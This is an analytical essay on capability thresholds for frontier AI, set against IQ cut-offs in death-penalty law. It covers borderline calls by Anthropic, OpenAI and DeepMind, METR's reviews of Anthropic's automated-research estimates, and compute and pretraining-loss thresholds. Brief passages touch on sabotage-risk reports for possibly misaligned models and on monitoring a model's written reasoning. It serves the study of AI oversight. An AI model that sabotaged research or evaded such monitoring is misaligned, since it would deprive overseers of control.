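Hearing further evidence, as *Hall* requires, is the most thorough response to a near miss and usually the most expensive. About 2.3% of the general population would score below 70 on an IQ test and another 2.5% between 70 and 75, so extending the range to 75 more than doubles the number of people who could ask for a hearing. But the burden on courts seems to have been modest, judging by Sotomayor's figure of 43 cases in 12 years. An AI regulator could face a higher proportion of borderline cases, because the leading models tend to have similar scores.

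Exam boards often let candidates who fail retake the exam, which is cheaper than a hearing. A second attempt helps those who were unlucky the first time, but if only those who failed retake the exam, the pass rate rises without any improvement in ability. It would be fairer to retest everyone within a set distance of the pass mark, whether they passed or failed.

Publishing the rounding rule takes almost no effort and would have avoided part of the Elevance dispute. A regulator could state that it keeps six decimal places, that a score exactly halfway rounds up, and that it never rounds twice. Everyone would then know in advance how it will decide a near miss, though the decision would be no more accurate.

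The remaining option is to keep the cut-off and accept that some people will just miss it. Even *Hall* did not rule this out. Hall's lawyers did not challenge the strict cut-off of 75 that some states used instead of 70. A defendant who scores 76 in one of those states has much the same complaint as Hall had at 71, but is less likely to have a true score of 70 or below.

### The case for bright lines

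A bright line is a cut-off that applies without exception, even in hard cases, so two people with the same score get the same result. In Smith's case, the lower courts acknowledged that the outcome depended largely on which expert the trial judge believed. A defendant with identical scores and a different judge might have been executed. Alito argued in *Hamm* that this is the arbitrariness that death-penalty law is supposed to prevent.

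Further evidence also contains error, usually of unknown size. In Smith's case, the trial court considered whether he could manage a bank account and buy groceries. IQ tests have a published standard error, but nobody has one for a judge's impression of such abilities. A hearing may therefore replace a small, known error with a larger, unknown one, and the result may look more accurate only because it took longer to reach.

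*Atkins* supports this argument. Before 2002, juries weighed a defendant's disability case by case, and Atkins's lawyers argued that juries could not do this reliably. The Court responded with a categorical ban. Alito wrote that if the category now depends on a case-by-case assessment of the defendant's life, there is no longer a reason to have one.

Bright-line rules are easier to plan around and to defend. A company can find out whether a rule will apply to it before it spends money. A regulator that never makes exceptions has less reason to fear lobbying, and companies can't cite an exception made for someone else to argue for their own.

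The argument is particularly strong when applied to AI developers. In a death-penalty hearing, each side can call an expert to test the defendant, but most of the further evidence about an AI model would come from its developer, which knows the model best and may have a great deal of money at stake. A rule that let developers explain away scores above a threshold would favour those with the best lawyers and the largest evaluation teams.

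But a cut-off removes less discretion than it seems to, because someone still has to choose the test, how to combine scores and how many decimal places to use. Sotomayor pointed out that one of the three methods Alito endorsed relies on an expert's judgement. A fixed formula also repeats any mistake in every case, whereas a hearing can sometimes reveal one.

The value of further evidence also depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. With a standard error of 2.6 points and no other information, a score of 71 puts a person on the correct side of 70 about 65% of the time, so even fairly unreliable evidence could improve the decision. At 75 the figure is 97%, and a hearing is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one, unless there is reason to suspect an error that the standard error leaves out. A rule can therefore set a fixed range of scores within which decision-makers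 consider more evidence, and require them to decide on the score alone outside it.

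## What have AI developers done when results could not settle the question?

AI developers decide their own borderline cases, often just before a release. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. For automated research, however, Anthropic treated its threshold as uncrossed in February and August 2026 while the evidence was unclear. It declared the threshold met in November, five days after an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

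### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model above it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which meant stronger protection against theft of the model and classifiers that blocked dangerous questions and answers.

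In one of Anthropic's tests, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, the average was 42%. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed the threshold. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Sonnet 4 without the safeguards.

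The decision was cautious, but on May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the safeguards. It changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic later disclosed a gap in the classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months.

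In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, developers have released stronger models than the one studied.

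OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but would treat it as High and turn on the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It again had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

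But this approach gives the same label to a model that is probably dangerous and to one that might be. Someone who learns only that OpenAI treats a model as High cannot tell whether the company thinks the chance of danger is 15% or 90%. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

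Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, which gives it a separate category for doubtful results. In June 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. It thought a version released within a few months might reach that level, so it tested more often and sped up work on safeguards. Outsiders learn more from this than from a precautionary "High". But the company can also release the model without the full safeguards, so the public depends on the company being right that the critical level is still some way off.

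Anthropic later faced a near-tie between two of its own models. Claude Opus 5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5, or better, on almost every automated biology benchmark. Anthropic did not have time to run studies with human participants on Opus 5, but judged it probably less dangerous than Mythos 5 because Opus 5 was weaker in general and an early version of it had done worse on one long biology task. Mahajan, writing on an online forum, accepted the conclusion but called the reasoning "deeply flawed".

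The criticism seems right. A model that is weaker overall can still match a stronger one at biology, especially if its developer gave it more biology training. Anthropic had responded to missing evidence about Opus 4 by assuming that the danger might be real, but when evidence was missing for Opus 5, it relied on general impressions, which suggested less danger.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research and development. The company could no longer show this with its usual tests because the model scored near the top on most of them, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

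The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven employees chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

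METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, raised several objections in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its original review, METR said Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five employees had never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16. METR expected Anthropic to correct the passage and dropped the objection from its updated review.

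The answer options were a bigger problem than the missing answer. An employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked the lowest box, "under 50%". If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost-ratio rule requires action above 10%, and the fifteen "under 50%" answers don't show whether the employees put the chance above or below that. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

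The follow-up could also bias the result, because Anthropic questioned only the five employees whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording favored the same conclusion. The introduction described the survey to employees as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because software developers' estimates had been unreliable in its earlier experiments.

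The argument also did not rule out AI speeding up research dramatically, even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. Models could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans chose the overall direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating an important field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

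This was a reasonable way to check the conclusion, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. METR sent Anthropic its review on April 27, more than two months after Opus 4.6 came out. The model had months of uneventful public use only because Anthropic had already released it.

Anthropic's policy at the time required an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided on February 10 that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but admitted that ruling out that level of ability was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. As a precaution, it therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. It could respond to the doubt in this way, without triggering the rule, because writing a report is far less burdensome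 than delaying a release.

### How the research threshold changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold that it was finding hard to rule out. The old policy had two thresholds for AI research, and the new one kept only the higher. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new wording, and Anthropic revised the new wording twice more:

| Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
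|---|---|
| Until February 2026, lower threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Until February 2026, higher threshold | A model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, for example by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| February 24, 2026 (version 3.0) | A model can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
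| April 2, 2026 (version 3.1) | The same, but the doubling must be in overall AI capabilities and not in researchers' productivity |
| July 8, 2026 (version 3.4) | Progress is, or looks set to be, at least twice a baseline rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase |

Anthropic made the April change because readers had found the doubling ambiguous. It could have meant that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that each researcher got twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning and wrote that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

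A calculation by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* shows that the two readings are far apart. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which would normally take three years at threefold a year.

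Those improvements depend on both researchers' labour and the computing power used to test ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, researchers would need to do nine times as much work (3²) to make improvements arrive three times as fast without more computing power. She gives a range of four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found.

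A company could therefore cross the productivity version of the threshold long before the capabilities version. LessWrong forum user wunan quotes a critic who noted that heavy users of a Claude model had reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean of over 3x. If accurate, those reports would have put Anthropic at or above the productivity threshold. Such self-reports are probably too high, but Anthropic clearly chose the version that was harder to meet.

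### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to July 15. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

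METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures for one leading indicator, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97.

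METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit an estimate of 1.97, but that is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. "Not yet by a factor of 2" presents a statistical tie as a result below the threshold, and the qualification that would have corrected this impression was in the private version.

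Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high is a fair reason to put the chance of having crossed the threshold below 50%. But the uncertainty should still be included, because a rule meant to give early warning should respond well before the chance reaches 50%. In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

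The choice of measure also affected how close the threshold looked. The August report covered "Model 2", a system Anthropic used only internally. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not give it many general skills. If so, a general index would understate how much the model was speeding up the work the threshold was about.

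### How certain was the doubling?

METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models on November 5, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal records, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear definition of success. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

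Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark results:

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions, which gave 1.1 to 2.9, fitted the data about equally well. The same gap between random error and total error makes guard bands hard to set for AI tests.

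The estimate had also been rising as new models arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces it from at least 1.5 in the documents for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, to about 1.7 in those for a Haiku model and 1.9 once METR counted unreleased models. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. From the public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. An outside body that checks such a threshold therefore needs results from unreleased models.

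If Anthropic happened to progress slowly during the baseline period, before late 2025, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's July policy partly guards against a slow baseline by using the higher of two possible rates, so a speed-up of 1.9 over METR's baseline could be smaller over Anthropic's.

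METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it only to about 1.7. But Anthropic's policy counts the whole increase as long as automation is a plausible cause of much of it. The policy therefore sets a lower standard of evidence for the cause, which only has to be plausible, than for the doubling, which Anthropic has to observe or expect.

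Suppose the benchmark interval of 1.5 to 2.8 captured all the error in Anthropic's leading indicator, and nothing else were known. An estimate of 1.97 would then mean about a 46% chance that the true speed-up was above 2. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would have acted once that chance passed 10%, which would have happened at an estimate of only about 1.6. Even if Anthropic had good reasons to halve the 46%, the resulting 23% would still have been well above the 10% threshold.

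### What the public could check

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching its conclusion. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

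Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible on its face, because if the worry is that AI research is speeding up too much, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

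The redactions matter more because the result was close to the threshold. If METR had found a speed-up of 1.1 or 5, readers could have been fairly confident that the true value was below or above 2 without seeing every input. At 1.9, a different judgement about a few pieces of evidence could change the answer. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine them.

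METR had more freedom to publish in November than in the spring. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report, although it did not use that right and redacted nothing. In November METR controlled its own conclusions but could not disclose most of its reasons. Readers could learn that METR disagreed with the description "less than two", which would otherwise have gone unchallenged, but they had to take its judgement largely on trust.

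### Met by forecast, but not by any model

Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said in its prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, wrote on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

On November 10, Anthropic amended the prospectus to report that it had now met the threshold. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on what it had observed from current models. On November 9, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

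Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The July policy allows for this by covering progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. For a threshold about speed, a forecast has an advantage over observation, because a company can confirm that its pace has doubled only after it has already been making faster progress for some time.

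When a company declares a capability threshold met based on a forecast, its duties are less clear. Some of Anthropic's commitments apply to a model above the threshold, but it had declared the threshold met without identifying such a model. The commitment to delay when Anthropic is in the lead is clearer, because that commitment also covers a model Anthropic is about to have. If a rule allows such forecasts, it should state whether the developer's duties start at once or only when the expected model arrives.

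### Do costly thresholds go undeclared?

One reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the old version created an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a higher threshold. Williams and Freund explain that crossing could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and that this incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk. The incentive has more influence in a statistical tie than in a clear case, where the evidence would contradict the company. In a tie, an honest evaluator could choose either answer, so the company may prefer the one that avoids the safeguards or pause.

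The decisions described here fit this argument fairly well. Anthropic and OpenAI applied biology safeguards under uncertainty when they were affordable, and Anthropic later described the cost of its own as reasonable. Anthropic did not declare the old research threshold crossed, which would have required the affirmative case, but it declared the new one met after reducing what meeting it would require. Williams and Freund describe the main unilateral commitment at the research threshold as pursuing goals in a published roadmap, and Anthropic does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

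There are other explanations for the November decision. The evidence was stronger than in February, and METR had just published its own conclusion. A prospectus also gives a company an incentive to disclose important risks, because investors can sue if it leaves one out. A threshold in a voluntary policy rarely carries a comparable penalty for under-reporting.

Milder consequences for crossing a threshold should make companies' declarations more honest, but they also make those declarations less useful. If crossing leads only to a report, the company will probably admit to it, and little else will change. Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy, on balance, to commitments that a company would not keep. They also observe that Anthropic continues to set its own goals and judge its own progress, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

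Mowshowitz argues for the opposite remedy, that companies should honour a threshold even when they believe the crossing "should not count". He predicts that they will instead change the threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He argues that a company in a hurry to release a model will always find a reason why its case is special. He accepts that a company may need to relax a bad rule, but wants much stronger grounds for doing so when a model is about to cross the threshold.

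Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and dropped the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting it was hard to show that a model had not crossed it. Either change may have been sensible, but when a rule changes just as a result becomes uncertain, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is correcting the rule or avoiding it. A fixed delay before changes take effect would make the difference clearer.

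### "Cannot rule out" against "not shown to exceed"

A developer that applies a duty when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold will act despite doubt, while one that waits until the model is "shown to exceed" the threshold will not. Both phrases are imprecise until someone specifies how much evidence is enough. If both mean 95% confidence, and the error is as large as METR's benchmark interval implies, then for a threshold of 2 the first developer would act on any estimate above about 1.5, and the second only on estimates above about 2.6.

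| True speed-up | Chance of acting if the developer "cannot rule out" 2 | Chance of acting if the estimate is above 2 | Chance of acting if "shown to exceed" 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 99.9% | 92% | 40% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 82% |

The permissive rule would miss a true speed-up of 2.5 more than half the time. The cautious rule would raise a false alarm nearly half the time when the true speed-up was 1.5. Anthropic's public statement in August fits the middle column best, because the company compared a central estimate with 2 and reported which was larger.

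The case for a "cannot rule out" standard is strongest when the safeguards impose little burden and a miss could kill many people, as with filters for questions about biological weapons. This standard also gives the developer a reason to test well, whereas "not shown to exceed" and a clause about clear leads both reward weak testing. Mahajan's complaint about Opus 5 shows that the incentive to test disappears if a company can rely on general impressions where test evidence is lacking.

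The cautious default can become permanent, which is a serious problem. Once models pass every quick test in biology, a developer can't rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold, however small the real danger. The safeguards then apply to every strong model. That may be acceptable for filters that most users never notice. But if the threshold triggers a pause in development, the company would have to stop until someone invents a better test, which would give it a strong reason to decide that it could rule out the threshold after all.

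## Do compute and training-loss thresholds avoid the problem?

Compute and training-loss thresholds avoid only part of the problem. Training compute and pretraining loss contain much less random error than benchmark scores, so fewer models are statistically tied on them. But careful estimates of one model's training compute can differ by a third, and companies measure loss on scales that aren't comparable. Models with the same compute or the same loss can also differ greatly in what they can do.

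### Two ways to count operations

A developer can count operations from the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

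The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation (the share of peak speed they reach in practice). Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 24 days at 40% utilisation. At 50% utilisation, they would perform 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold.

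The two methods can disagree even when both are applied correctly. Some developers save memory by computing intermediate results twice, which can add a third to the computation. The chips would then perform about 1.12 × 10²⁵ operations to produce the same model.

Outsiders have to guess most of these inputs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, most of which used under 10²⁶ operations, covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In reply, Vladimir Nesov revised his estimate for some earlier Claude Opus models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which by the formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. The first estimate is well above the threshold in California and New York,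 and the second is below it.

### A 30% error near the EU threshold

At the full 30% error that the EU's guidelines permit, any reported figure between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ is tied with the threshold of 10²⁵.

If the 30% is a 95% range, the standard error is about 15%, and a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ has about a 23% chance of truly being above the threshold. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost-ratio rule would require notification once the reported figure reached about 8.4 × 10²⁴, the size of the example model.

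That calculation treats the error as random, but a provider can choose its estimation method. If the true total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, reports of 9.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ are both within the permitted margin. A provider with several defensible estimates has a reason to report the lowest.

The permitted error of 30% is also large compared with the pace of progress. If training compute grows threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, 30% is about three months' growth. Epoch's intervals for earlier record holders extended roughly six to nine weeks of progress either side of the score. Measured this way, a compute figure with the full permitted error is less precise than a capability index. But developers with good records should have errors much smaller than 30%, and most models are far from the threshold.

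### What belongs in the total?

A rule also has to specify which operations count. The example model might have this history:

| Work | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Running total (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Writing synthetic training text | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 9.7 |
| An earlier pretraining run, abandoned | 1.0 | 10.7 |

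The outcome depends on whether the abandoned run's compute counts. The run left nothing in the final model, but the developer may have learned from it which settings to avoid. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and gives pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning as examples. These examples don't make clear whether a failed run qualifies.

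The compute behind synthetic data is even harder to count. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters uses 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations to write 500 billion tokens. If the developer kept only a tenth of what the teacher wrote, the teacher used 4 × 10²⁴, which puts the new model above the threshold even without the abandoned run. If the teacher was trained on 10 trillion tokens, that took another 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model gets some of the benefit. Counting all of that training compute would put almost any model with a strong teacher over the threshold, but counting none of it would let developers pass capabilities to models whose counted compute is low.

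Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, since a model may make many attempts at a task and learn from only a few. Chips also tend to run at lower utilisation while a model is generating text, so a hardware-based estimate of compute that assumes pretraining utilisation throughout will be too high.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) addresses the same problem in a proposal to cap the compute that companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield accept that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw perfectly. They would rather count a harmless activity than miss a harmful one, and they ignore activities that use very little compute. In the example, they would count the abandoned run and leave out the fine-tuning. This would make the total larger but leave less to argue about.

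### What an exact count would miss

Even if everyone agreed on the exact compute total, it would measure how much arithmetic went into the model, which is only a guide to what the model can do.

For a given training method, compute is a good guide to capability. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that training loss falls predictably as developers increase a model's size, data and compute. But training methods keep improving. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a developer can match this year's 10²⁶-operation model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A threshold of 10²⁶ would miss both later models, even if developers counted operations exactly.

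Kaplan thinks this has already largely happened. He expects that a developer could remain at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his essay by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

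Anthropic's disclosure covers "most" of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did. The states' threshold may therefore still cover the strongest models while missing those just behind them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency triples each year, that tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress.

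### Thresholds that follow the largest run

A rule can keep up with growing compute by covering every new model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest existing model's. But any error in the estimate for the largest model then shifts the threshold.

If a regulator believes the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. If the run really used 2 × 10²⁶, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁵, and every model between the two is wrongly exempted. With ten models spread evenly between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale, that would be about four models. An error in the largest run's total shifts the threshold for every model in the same direction, while an error in an ordinary model's total changes only that model's status.

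The winner's curse makes the line more likely to be too high than too low. If five developers have runs of equal size and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 15%, the highest estimate will be about 18% too high on average. Setting the line too high would benefit developers of smaller models.

A new record for the largest training run also raises the relative threshold. If one company doubles the record, the rule may no longer cover a model that another company is about to finish, even though that model is no safer than before. To prevent this, a regulator could keep a fixed minimum threshold alongside the relative one, and update the relative one once a year from a figure that the record holder has filed.

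### A common limit on loss

Pretraining loss is closer to capability than compute is, because it measures how well the model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the evaluator takes the probability *p* that the model gave that token based on the preceding text and calculates −ln(*p*). The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69. OpenAI calls this quantity "log-perplexity".

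*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's own models as a first step. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His one example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal and this example in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

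GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model at 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

According to 机器之心's summary, he argues that loss condenses broad ability into one number and does not hit a ceiling as easily as a benchmark does. He also argues that it may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, and that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may carry its own risks.

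Loss can also be very precise. With 10 million independent tokens and a standard deviation of 1.5 in loss per token, the standard error would be about 0.0005. The real error is larger because tokens in the same file are correlated. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also notes that OpenAI concedes its test set is small.

### Equal loss, different ability

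Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. He compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's scale) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's scale) | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
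| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models are tied on loss to three decimal places, but the last scores more than ten points higher than the first on the index, a gap far wider than Epoch's published intervals for models of that period. A larger test text might not separate their losses. Two models built on the same pretrained base have the same pretraining loss, because it is measured before the training that makes them different.

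Training loss and capability scores can also rank models differently. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If that is right, a low loss is a good reason to apply a duty to a model, but exempting one because of its high loss is hard to justify.

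METR has suggested that the disagreement may arise because some models make better use of long answers than others. A model that gains from writing more can improve on benchmarks while its loss barely changes. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a research note that received less review than METR's usual reports.

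Loss can be misleading even without reinforcement learning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that loss does not always favour the more accurate model, because it also penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose two models choose between two possible next words. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, so its loss is 0.50. The other is right more often, 82% of the time, but always gives its choice a probability of 95%, so its loss is worse, at 0.58.

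### Why companies can't compare their losses directly

Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If the companies adopted a common limit of 0.70 but each used its own scale, Anthropic would have fallen below it with its first model, while OpenAI would still be above it.

Part of the difference comes from the test text, because some text is easier to predict. OpenAI uses its own code, and Anthropic uses different data.

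Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also differ. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The loss per token is 0.77 for the model whose tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and 0.63 for the one whose tokenizer splits it into 1,600. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard.

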